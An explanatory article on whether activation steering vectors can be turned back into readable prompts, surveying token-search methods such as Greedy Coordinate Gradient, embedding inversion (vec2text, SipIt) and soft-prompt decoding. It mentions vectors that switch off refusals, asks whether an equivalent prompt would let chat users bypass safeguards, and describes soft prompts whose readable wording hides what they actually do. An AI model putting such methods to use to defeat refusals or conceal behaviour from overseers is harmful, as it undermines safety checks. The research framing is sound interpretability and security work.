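# Inverting steering vectors into readable text instructions

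## What a steering vector is and what it would mean to write it as a prompt

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs to change what it writes. For example, the right vector makes a model answer an English question in German, even though the question doesn't mention German. Adding the vector doesn't change the model's trained weights. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used steering vectors to change the topic, tone and language of a model's answers, and to switch its refusals of harmful requests on and off.

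Most people instead control a language model by putting instructions in the prompt, the text the model receives before it begins its answer. Inverting a steering vector means looking for a prompt that has the same effect as the vector, preferably one that a person can read. For the German vector, the result would ideally be something like "answer in German". Whether this is realistic depends on some details of how these models work and on how close the match needs to be.

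### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, called the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately.

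*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave what is now the usual description of how layers pass information to each other. Each token has a residual stream, a running sum that starts as the token's embedding. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its result back, and layers exchange information only through the sum. The value of the sum for one token at one layer is an activation. An activation has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards, and can have tens of thousands in large models. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

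Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a person with access to the model's internals can intervene by adding a vector to that sum. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever is added stays there unless a later layer removes it.

### The steering update and the German vector

Steering is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is an activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. The later layers then process h′ as if the earlier layers had produced it.

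Some early methods found v by gradient descent, which required a new optimisation for every vector. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) instead ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it continued other texts. Given "I hate you because", the steered GPT-2-XL wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" in the best of three attempts.

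A single pair of texts carries a lot of accidents with it, so the common practice is to average over many. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, did this for written instructions, among them "the answer should be in German". They took a collection of ordinary queries, such as a request for some facts about the footballer Lionel Messi, and made a second copy of each with the instruction attached. They ran the model on both copies and recorded the activation at the last token. The steering vector is the average difference:

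v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ)]

where xᵢ is the i-th query, xᵢ⁺ is the same query with the instruction, and N is the number of queries. This is the difference-of-means vector. The footballer appears on both sides and cancels, and what remains should be whatever the instruction contributes to a typical query.

Im and Li (2025) show in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the mean of the differences is the best fixed vector by one measure. Adding it to every "without" activation minimizes the mean squared distance to the "with" partners. They also note that this guarantees nothing for an individual query, which may be far from the average.

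Stolfo and colleagues then scaled the vector to length one and added it at a single layer, at every token. They set the strength α just high enough to raise the activation's component along v to its average on queries that contained the instruction. Other groups choose α by trial. Its size is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the length of v and the number of layers that receive it. Im and Li tried values from 0.5 to 3, while Turner's group typically stayed below 15. Too much strength breaks the model's output. In *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors*, Leino and Karlgren (2025) raised the strength of a "conversational style" vector from 0.05 to 0.07, and one answer collapsed into repetitions of "you're gonna". The choice of α therefore affects what an inverse prompt would have to reproduce, which at a high setting might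 be broken text.

Stolfo's group tested four models on format and language instructions. With no instruction and no steering, the models complied by accident about 10% of the time. Steering raised that to about 30%. The vectors clearly capture part of the instruction, but their effect is much weaker than the showpiece examples might suggest.

### Why anyone wants the prompt back

The person who chooses the texts used to build a steering vector v also gives it its label. A label such as "answer in German" may be wrong, or may describe only part of what v does. For example, Leino and Karlgren built vectors that move answers from English to Finnish, normally using 997 pairs of sentences and their translations. When they built one from a single pair, which happened to be about printers, and asked the model why veins appear blue, it replied in decent Finnish about the ink in inkjet cartridges.

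A side effect like the printer is easy to spot, but a person can't find subtler ones by looking at several thousand numbers. One check that takes little compute is to convert the vector directly into vocabulary scores, using the same step that turns a final activation into next-token probabilities. For the German vector, Stolfo and colleagues got "die", "im", "dies" and "gener" at the top, which looks right. For Urdu they got "Islam", "Pakistan" and "Pak". That vector might make the model answer in Urdu or write about Pakistan, and a list of associated words can't settle which. A prompt could, at least in principle, because one can run it and see whether it has the same effect as the vector.

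Whether a steering vector can be written as a prompt also matters for security. Adding a vector requires access to the model's internals, whereas anyone with a chat window can type a prompt. If a prompt had the same effect as a vector that switches off refusals, any chat user could use it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, warn against assuming that such a prompt exists.

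The suspicion that some steering vectors have no equivalent prompt goes back to Turner and colleagues. They imagined a model that has learned from eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may have internal mechanisms for both eloquence and mathematics, but since no training text combined the two, "there may exist no prompt" that brings out both at once. A steering vector might activate both. The 2023 version supported this with results in which steering beat prompting. The later conference version, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), keeps the thought experiment and the statement that steering "may elicit capabilities which prompting cannot", but drops the appeal to those results and the claim to the best scores in the field.

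That retreat seems right. In the 2025 experiments, steering still beat a prompting baseline at turning positive film reviews negative (39.5% against 26.5%), though the steered text was noticeably less fluent. This only shows that the vector was better than the prompt tested. The thought experiment also has a gap. An accurate model of the training data would give eloquent mathematics a low probability after the sort of text people write, but the training data barely constrain what the model does after strings nobody would write, and those strings are prompts too.

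### What counts as an inverse

The model's activation is h(x) on a query x, and h(p, x) when a candidate prompt p comes before the query. Steering changes h(x) to h(x) + αv. This is the target activation, and p can match it in three different senses.

An *exact inverse* is a prompt p that exactly reproduces the steered activations: h(p, x) = h(x) + αv. To keep the rest of the computation the same, this equality must hold at every token the later layers use. If only the last token matches, attention can still bring in differences from other tokens. Mishra and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, steered activations almost surely have no exact inverse.

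An *approximate inverse* is a prompt p that brings the activation within a stated distance ε of the target: ‖h(p, x) − h(x) − αv‖ ≤ ε. An empty prompt leaves the activation unchanged, so its distance from the target is α‖v‖, the length of the added vector. The tolerance ε must be smaller than this, or an empty prompt would count as an approximate inverse.

A *behavioural inverse* is a prompt that produces the same outputs as the steering vector, whatever happens inside the model. "The same outputs" can mean identical probabilities for each next token, identical text, or only that a judge finds the same property in both. If the property is "the answer is in German", the prompt "Answer in German" passes on most current models, so no search is needed. The stricter versions are harder to meet because the prompt must also reproduce the vector's side effects.

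The original instruction may not be a good approximate inverse of v, even though v was computed from it. The instruction moves each query's activation somewhat differently, and v is the average of those movements. At strength 1, measured at the last token, the instruction misses the target by exactly the difference between that query's movement and the average. The miss is zero for all queries only if every query moves identically, an idealised case that Im and Li use as an illustration. If these differences are longer than v, the correct instruction leaves the activations further from the target than an empty prompt does, even though it still gets the model to speak German.

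A steering vector and a prompt can also differ in which tokens they affect. Steering at every token alters the activations of all the tokens in the question about Messi, but an instruction placed after the question can't alter them, because attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

Leino and Karlgren offer a behavioural comparison between a vector and the obvious sentence. They asked Poro, a 34-billion-parameter Finnish and English model, 100 questions in English. In one run they steered it with the Finnish vector, and in another they gave it the system prompt "Answer the user's question in Finnish", written in Finnish. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 4:

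| | Fluency of the Finnish | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 3.67 | 2.47 |
| System prompt | 3.06 | 2.66 |

The vector gave more thorough Finnish than the sentence did, but slightly worse answers. This shows that a sentence with the right meaning can have a measurably different effect from the vector's. It isn't evidence that no sentence could match the vector, because a model that follows instructions better would presumably narrow the gap in Finnish.

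### One query or every query, fluent or readable

The same steering vector v is applied whether the query is the question about Messi, a request for a poem or a tax query. A string might reproduce v's effect on the Messi question through some quirk of that question and have no such effect on the poem request, in which case it inverts only that one steered run. To invert the vector, a string has to reproduce its effect across queries, including queries that weren't used to find the string. In practice, the search adds up the mismatch over a batch of queries, and the resulting string is then tested on new ones.

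Another distinction gets blurred more often, between text that is fluent and text that is readable in the sense that matters here. Fluency is something a language model can score. It is the average cross-entropy per token,

−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where P is the probability the model gives to each token tᵢ after the ones before it, and n is the number of tokens. Low values mean that each token was a likely continuation. Readable text is text that a person understands as a statement of the intended effect, and no formula measures that. Take a bland German sentence about a meeting at nine o'clock. It is perfectly fluent, and placed before an English question it might well tip a model into German, but a reader who found it at the end of a search would learn about a meeting. On the other hand "german only answer pls" is poor English, and everyone knows what it means.

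### Searching for the prompt token by token

Suppose we want to find a 20-token string p that minimizes the loss, which is the mismatch with the target activations summed over a batch of queries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about two million ways to change a single token of p. A search needs hundreds of such steps, and running the model on every candidate at each step would be far too slow. We can't apply gradient descent directly either, because tokens are discrete and there is no token halfway between "cat" and "tax".

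The standard way around this starts by writing each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same embedding as looking the token up, but the multiplication has a gradient. We can therefore calculate the slope of the loss for each entry, which is how fast the loss changes as that entry increases. The estimated effect of replacing token a with token b at some position is the slope for b minus the slope for a.

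Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, describe how a widely used version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, turns this into a loop:

1. Start with an arbitrary string, run the model on it and compute the loss.
2. Run one backward pass, the computation that yields gradients. The result is a table with a row for every position and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and it scores all two million swaps at once.
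3. Keep the tokens with the best scores, and draw a batch of swaps at random from among them. In their own experiments Cardoso and colleagues drew 32 candidates at a time, using the top 512 tokens.
4. Run the model on each candidate string to get its true loss.
5. Keep the winner, go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Step 4 is there because the scores are only estimates. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but replacing a token is a large one, so a swap with an excellent score can make the string worse. The search also gets stuck. Cardoso and colleagues found that strings optimised in parallel often ended with drastically different losses, depending on where each started. A failed run is therefore weak evidence that no good string exists.

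The scoring trick comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to fool text classifiers. The method mostly changes single characters, to raise the loss rather than lower it. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto moved the classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech". The method needs only one forward and one backward pass to pick the most promising change. It edits one input at a time, and each edit is a solution for that input only.

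Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to prompts in *AutoPrompt*. They inserted the same few "trigger" tokens next to every input and searched for tokens that made a model fill in a blank with the right answer across whole batches of examples. Their best prompt for judging film reviews with the model RoBERTa put "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review and classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly. Their hand-written prompt, "this movie was" followed by a blank, got 85.2%. They acknowledge that the automatic prompts are harder to interpret than the ones people write.

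The search returns strings like that mostly because the loss measures only the effect and has no term for grammar or sense. Fluent strings are also very rare. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. If we allow a generous 100 sensible continuations at each position, 10⁴⁰ of these strings are fluent, or one in 10⁵⁴. If even a tiny share of the rest have the desired effect, they far outnumber the fluent strings that have it.

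Swapping one token at a time makes the problem worse. Turning one good sentence into another usually means changing several words together, and the versions in between are nonsense. The search scores each version only by its loss, so nothing leads it through worse versions to a good sentence, and it accepts a stray token that lowers the loss slightly. Some of these tokens are related to the task. For the position an athlete plays, AutoPrompt found "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which isn't a sentence but is recognisably about sport.

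One can restrict the search, but this makes it less likely to succeed. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this when replacing whole words in film reviews, where careless swaps change the meaning. They allowed a replacement only if its embedding was close to the original's and it was the same part of speech, and they left function words alone. With at most two swaps per review, they fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had got right. A softer option is to add the cross-entropy to the loss as a penalty. Cardoso and colleagues describe a method that runs several penalty weights side by side, and its results range from fluent prompts with a weak effect to garbled ones with a strong effect. Even at the fluent end, the penalty only rewards likely text, so the sentence about the nine o'clock meeting would score very well on it.

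## Recovering text from vectors that text produced

A token search can fail because it got stuck or because no suitable string exists, and it's hard to tell which. If the target vector came from running a model on an actual text, a suitable string must exist, because that text fits exactly. Researchers have become good at recovering it. They do this mostly out of concern for privacy, since many companies store and transmit such vectors assuming that nobody can turn them back into text.

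### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Much of this work concerns text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector. Passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors, so search engines use them to find relevant documents. (A text embedding is different from the embedding of a single token, which is only a row in a table.) Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced vec2text, a method for getting the passage back from its vector. It looks for the text x̂ whose embedding is most similar to the target e:

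x̂ = arg maxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Here φ is the embedding model, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

There are too many possible texts to try them all, so Morris and colleagues trained a language model on millions of examples to write a passage directly from its vector. This model gets many of the words right but almost never the whole text. They then trained a second model, the corrector, which writes a new guess from the target vector, the current guess, the embedding of that guess, and the difference between the two vectors. The embedding model then embeds the new guess, and the process repeats for up to 50 rounds.

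In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess, with a similarity of 0.85, described an artist of that name born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. The second had the right profession and year but gave the birth date as 18 August and the birthplace as "Egeland". The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

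The share of texts that vec2text recovers perfectly depends heavily on their length and on how hard it searches:

| Embedding model | Average length | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds, several guesses kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

The last column shows results when the method keeps several candidate texts after each round and continues with those whose embeddings are closest to the target. The 8% for longer texts understates how much of the text is recovered, because most of the words are still right.

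Most of the corrector's accuracy comes from comparing the embedding of its guess with the target embedding. When Morris and colleagues trained a corrector that never saw the embedding of its own guess, it recovered 4.2% of texts after 50 rounds, against 52.0% for the normal version in the same test. The starting point has little effect. Starting with 32 random tokens gave 50.0% after 20 rounds, and starting with the first model's guess gave 51.6%. Token search, by contrast, depends a lot on where it starts. One likely reason is that token search can only swap one token at a time, whereas the corrector can rewrite the whole sentence at once.

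Vec2text depends on the target being very close to the embedding of a real text. Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in the vector. This barely hurt search results, but it reduced the overlap between recovered and original text to 13% of its former level. They note that training on noisy vectors might reduce some of this loss.

### Newer embedding models and less training

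Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, retrained vec2text for two newer commercial embedding models. Their test texts included written instructions of 60 to 80 characters, roughly what one would hope to recover from a steering vector. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health instructions exactly. Many health questions may share stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", which would make them easier to recover. Short pieces of code were the hardest. Although these rates are well below the 92% from 2023, they don't show that newer embeddings are safer, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and kept a single guess.

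Training is the expensive part. Elaasar and Lopes used 8.8 million passages and about 60 hours on five GPUs for the OpenAI model alone, and a different embedding model needs its own run. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, got around this by training one text generator for an embedding model of their own. To attack another embedding model, they fit a matrix W that converts its vectors into theirs:

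W = arg min Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − bᵢW‖²

where bᵢ is the other model's embedding of the i-th text and aᵢ is their own model's embedding of it. This is ordinary least squares, so W comes out of a single calculation. With 1,000 pairs, the recovered texts scored between 38 and 46 on Rouge-L, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many words two texts share in the same order. Vec2text stayed below 20 when it had only 1,000 pairs to learn from. Chen and colleagues also describe a single pair as enough for a partly successful attack, but that is generous. One pair gave a Rouge-L of about 10, and random vectors gave 7.

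*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) needs no advance training. An off-the-shelf language model proposes the next token, and a linear map like W, refitted during the search, estimates each candidate text's embedding. Only the most promising candidates go to the real embedding model. On web passages embedded with text-embedding-3-small, this method reached a Rouge-L of 26. ALGEN scored 14 in the same test, using 1,000 pairs from a different kind of text. Other work changes how the text is generated. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026), for example, recovers all the tokens in parallel instead of one after another.

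Methods that need little training usually recover the subject and some of the wording. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, compared the published attacks and found that all of them need either access to the embedding model or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings. This is an obstacle for someone who has stolen only embeddings, but not for someone trying to invert a steering vector, who has the whole model.

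### Different prompts give different activations

Developers train text embedding models to summarise meaning. An ordinary language model's activations serve to predict the next token, so they might discard whatever doesn't help with that. Many steps in a transformer lose information when taken alone. If two prompts produced the same activation, no method could tell which one it came from.

In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that the function from a prompt to its last token's activation after the final layer is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts give different activations. The theorem covers prompts up to the model's maximum length.

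The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′. Let θ stand for all the weights of the model and r(s; θ) for the last token's activation, and consider the squared distance

d(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The components of a standard transformer are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them exactly near any point. So d is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand. If the prompts differ at the end, they set the weights so that the last activation is the token's embedding plus a marker of its position. If the prompts differ earlier, they make an attention head carry the difference from the first mismatch to the last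 token.

Developers draw a model's starting weights at random from a continuous distribution, so the weights have zero probability of landing in a set with zero volume. There are finitely many pairs of prompts up to the maximum length, so this holds for all of them at once. Nikolaou and colleagues show that training almost surely doesn't move the weights into the bad set either. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but can't reduce it to zero volume, except in cases that themselves have probability zero. The model is therefore still almost surely injective after any finite number of steps.

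The theorem concerns exact real numbers, but computers round, which matters for long prompts. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. If the computer stores each in 16 bits, there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible activations. The model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly 2⁶⁷⁹⁰⁰ prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of them must share a last-token activation. This argument doesn't apply to prompts of a few dozen tokens, because there are far fewer of them than possible activations.

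Injectivity also doesn't determine how far apart the activations are, so Nikolaou and colleagues measured the distances. They ran several models on 100,000 prompts and compared all five billion pairs. No pair came within 10⁻⁶, the threshold they set for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They found no collisions among these pairs either, which numbered more than 343 billion per model.

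### SipIt recovers the prompt one token at a time

SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, finds the only prompt that fits, given the activations of every token at one layer. The activation at position t depends only on the first t tokens, because attention never carries information from later tokens to earlier ones.

Suppose the hidden prompt is "answer in German" and each word is one token. SipIt runs the model on candidate first tokens until one, "answer", reproduces the first recorded activation. It keeps that token and tries candidates for the second until "answer in" reproduces the second activation, then finds "German" the same way. The injectivity argument also applies to a single token after a fixed beginning, so almost surely only one candidate can match at each position.

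For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, this takes at most T × |V| tests. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is a million tests, compared with 10⁹⁴ possible strings in a blind search. The number is smaller only because there is a target at every position, so tokens can be tested one at a time. If only the effect of the whole string is known, there is no way to tell whether the third token is right until the other 19 are.

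Testing candidates in a good order reduces the number of tests much further. The released code adjusts a free input vector by gradient descent so that its activation approaches the target, as Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) describe in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. After each step the code tests the nearest actual token and crosses it off if it doesn't match.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 random strings. It recovered every token of every prompt in 28 seconds on average. Testing the vocabulary in random order also recovered everything, but took 3,890 seconds. Hard Prompts, an older method that optimises unconstrained vectors and then replaces them with the nearest tokens, took 6,133 seconds and recovered nothing. The comparison is harsh because Hard Prompts looks for a prompt with a desired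 effect, and a prompt can have that effect without sharing any tokens with the original. Still, the result shows that a general prompt search can fail even when an exact answer exists.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt still finds the right token from an inexact activation if the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates at that position. They also tested it on quantised models, whose weights have been rounded to save memory. It fully recovered all 50 prompts of 10 tokens from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, taking an average of 112 seconds for Mistral and 549 for Llama. It tried about 60 tokens per position for Mistral and 270 for Llama, roughly 0.2% of each vocabulary.

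They also found no collisions in quantised models. They write that quantisation more than doubles the smallest distance between activations. Their figures support this for the 8-bit versions, but the increase is only 79% for 4-bit Llama and 54% for 4-bit Mistral. This discrepancy doesn't affect the recovery results.

Słowikowski and Majewski, who weren't involved in SipIt, ran its released code on 100 ten-token prompts with GPT-2 Small. It recovered all of them, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own variant, which finishes optimising the free vector before testing any tokens, recovered 96% of the prompts at its most thorough setting and took 30.6 seconds per token. Most of the variant's mistakes involved common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie in a crowded region, so a small error in the vector leads to the wrong neighbour. Names and technical terms were easier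 to recover.

Their variant also shows how to check a recovered prompt without the original. When all the tokens are right, the summed squared error between the recomputed and recorded activations stays around 10⁻¹¹. The error jumps at the first wrong token and keeps growing because every later activation depends on that token. By the end of the prompt, it is about ten orders of magnitude larger than the error for a correct prompt.

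### When only the last activation is available

A difference-of-means vector usually comes from last-token activations, so the most relevant case is the one where only the last token's activation is available. By the theorem, that activation identifies the whole prompt. But SipIt can't recover the prompt from it, because it has no activation to compare the first token with. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work.

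In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter, a small network that converts a last-token activation into input vectors for a second language model. The second model then writes out the text. For 16-token Wikipedia passages, the method recovered about half the words. The word-overlap score fell from 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones, though the output preserved the general topic much better. To check that the second model wasn't just writing plausible Wikipedia sentences, they also trained adapters on activations paired with unrelated texts, and performance dropped sharply.

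They adapted vec2text to the same task. Its first guesses were nearly as good on Wikipedia, but the correction loop, which works well on text embeddings, did not improve them. The word-overlap score for Mistral-7B stayed at 0.38 after 50 rounds of correction, and the score for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.37 to 0.35. Given the activation for a passage about the actor and comedian Phil LaMarr, vec2text wrote about an actor called David A. Smith, and correction changed little except his date of birth. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference between two last-token activations is less informative for editing than the difference between two text embeddings.

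Even when a source text exists and the activation determines it, current methods recover only part of the text from a single activation. Nikolaou and colleagues write that if an inversion method fails, "it is not because the information is missing". That is right for activations that came from a prompt, but it doesn't carry over to steering vectors.

### Why a difference of means has no source text

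The phrase "hence invertible" in the title of Nikolaou and colleagues' paper applies only to activations that some prompt produced. Doubling is an injective function on the whole numbers, so 7 can be recovered from 14, but no whole number doubles to 15. Similarly, different prompts can have different activations while most points in activation space correspond to no prompt. SipIt and vec2text both start from a vector that some text produced, and neither comes with a guarantee for other vectors.

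A difference-of-means vector v is an average of differences between activations. Each of those activations has a source text, but there is no reason why v itself should be the activation of any text. The subtraction removes everything that a query's two activations share, leaving only the change between them. A real prompt's activation can't omit that shared content, because it has to represent a particular text at a particular position.

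Subtraction alone would be easy to undo. If v comes from a single pair, anyone who knows the query can add its activation back to v and get exactly the activation of a real text, the query with the instruction. For example, adding the "Hate" activations back to Turner and colleagues' original vector gives the activations for "Love", from which SipIt could recover the text. Averaging over many pairs prevents this, because the same addition then misses the real activation by the difference between the instruction's effect on that query and its average effect. SipIt can tolerate this error only if it's less than half the distance between the two closest candidate tokens, and averaging doesn't guarantee that. Separately, Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on steered activations to test whether a steered activation could still happen to match some other prompt.

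A trained inverter will produce text from any vector, including v. *inversedMixup* (2026) uses this deliberately, blending embeddings and having a language model turn the blend into new training examples. The blend doesn't need a source text for that purpose. With a steering vector, this behaviour could easily mislead. When Zhao and colleagues gave their adapted vec2text the activation for a note about a 35-year-old woman with heavy periods and fatigue, its first guess was a fluent sentence about a man who was born and died in New York City. That activation did have a source text, but of a kind the inverter hadn't seen in training. A difference of averages is even further from its training data, so a readable sentence from an inverter is at most a candidate. Testing it would require placing it before new queries and measuring whether it shifts their activations by roughly v.

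## Reading soft prompts by their nearest words

Tokens are discrete, so gradient descent can't adjust them in small steps. Researchers therefore often place a few vectors where the model would normally receive token embeddings, and optimise them until the model behaves as they want. These vectors are called a soft prompt. They come before the query, as ordinary prompt text would, and the model's weights don't change. Most soft prompts adapt a model to a task such as judging film reviews, but researchers could use the same procedure to search for one that reproduces the effect of a steering vector.

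This would leave us with another set of optimised vectors that have no guaranteed wording. They at least look easier to read than a steering vector, because they have the same format as the embeddings of real tokens. The simplest decoding replaces each vector pᵢ with the token w whose embedding E(w) is closest to it:

wᵢ = arg max_w pᵢ · E(w)

This version measures closeness by the dot product, while others use Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. SipIt can test each nearest token against a recorded activation, but a soft prompt has no such record, so decoding alone can't reveal a wrong word.

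### A soft prompt that does one task and reads as another

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how misleading these readings can be. Their hypothesis is that we can pick any text at all, even a description of the wrong task, and find a soft prompt that has this text as its nearest words and still does the right task almost as well as the best soft prompt of the same length. They searched for such prompts by minimising

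ℓ′(p) = ℓ(p) + γ ‖p − E(t)‖² / L

where ℓ(p) is the usual loss on the task, E(t) is the sequence of embeddings of the chosen text t, and L is the number of tokens. The weight γ sets how strongly the search pulls the soft prompt towards the text. They mostly used 0.01, and they started each search at E(t) itself.

The experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and combined five classification tasks with 62 chosen texts: 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random passages from a large text collection. For comparison, soft prompts of the same lengths were trained with γ = 0, which lets them take any values.

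| Task | Accuracy, free soft prompt | Accuracy, tied to an irrelevant text | Overlap of nearest words with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

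The relative loss of accuracy averages about 1.4%. One soft prompt sorted news by topic with 89.2% accuracy, though its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. Another graded film reviews about as well as a free soft prompt, and its nearest words were a line of C++ code.

Soft prompts tied to a correct description of the task did no better, losing 1.6% on average. The choice of text still made some difference, since prompts tied to instructions for other tasks lost about 2.2% and those tied to random passages lost only 0.6%. Some readings also contain traces of the task. In one sentence about people who are "passive sheep", the search for a five-grade review prompt changed "passive" to "terrible".

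Larger models lost less accuracy. In classifying reviews as positive or negative, the loss fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. All of these models are small by present standards, so applying the trend to current ones is an extrapolation. Very short texts were harder to imitate, and the overlap stayed below 60% for texts of only four tokens.

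### Why a fluent reading can't be trusted

Nearest-word decoding is a kind of rounding. Just as 2.6 and 3.4 both round to 3, infinitely many vectors around a token's embedding decode to that token. If a soft prompt does something that its nearest words don't, the difference must come from the exact position of its vectors, which rounding discards. Khashabi and colleagues argue that small differences in position can have large effects because the many layers of a deep network can amplify them.

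A fluent reading is therefore no more trustworthy than a garbled one. All the irrelevant texts in the experiment were sensible before the search began, and they mostly stayed sensible. Khashabi and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that ranks job applicants with a soft prompt whose nearest words are a harmless description of the task, although the prompt discriminates against a minority. This could happen deliberately or by accident.

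The experiment shows that prompts can be deliberately built to have misleading nearest words, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) examines ordinary soft prompts for six models. Training started from the embeddings of randomly sampled tokens, and by the end 84–100% of the vectors for each model still had their starting token as the nearest word, even though in five of the models they had moved far from it (median cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.34). Decoding these prompts therefore mostly returns the random tokens they started from.

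Some soft prompts aren't close to any token. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) measured this for speech adapters, which are networks that turn recorded speech into input vectors for a language model. The vectors had a median cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.14 to the nearest token, whereas real tokens had a similarity of 0.55 to 0.63 to their own nearest neighbours.

We can check a reading by running the decoded words as a prompt. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that the decoded words keep none of the soft prompt's improvement.

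### Rounding at every step

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, round during the search instead of only at the end. Their algorithm, PEZ, keeps a soft prompt P as a working copy and repeats three steps:

1. Replace each vector in P with the nearest token embedding. This gives P′, a string of real tokens.
2. Run the model on P′ and compute the gradient of the loss there.
3. Apply that gradient to the working copy: P ← P − η∇L(P′), where η is the step size.

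After a set number of rounds, the nearest tokens to P are the answer.

The method computes the gradient at P′ but applies it to P, because rounding P itself would erase small steps. Suppose there are only two tokens, at 0 and 1 on a line, P starts at 0, and each gradient step adds 0.2. If we round P after every step, 0.2 goes back to 0 and the search never moves. Without rounding, P reaches 0.6 after three steps, and its nearest token is then 1.

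PEZ avoids the waywardness problem because it evaluates the loss only on real tokens, so a string's good score must come from the tokens themselves. PEZ strings are less accurate than soft prompts, however. When GPT-2 Large classified film reviews as positive or negative, its accuracy was 88.1% with PEZ strings, 93.4% with a soft prompt and 80.8% with no added prompt. Unlike soft prompts, PEZ strings can be moved to other models. Strings found on GPT-2 Large raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B, a model about nine times larger, from 58.7% to 72.4%.

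PEZ did worse when Patel and colleagues tested it on yes/no questions about a passage. Its accuracy stayed at 38%, the same as with no prompt, while a soft prompt reached 62%. They interpret this as PEZ failing to converge. But the two figures add up to 100%, which is what we'd see if the model always answered "no" in one case and always "yes" in the other, so the soft prompt may not have learned the task either.

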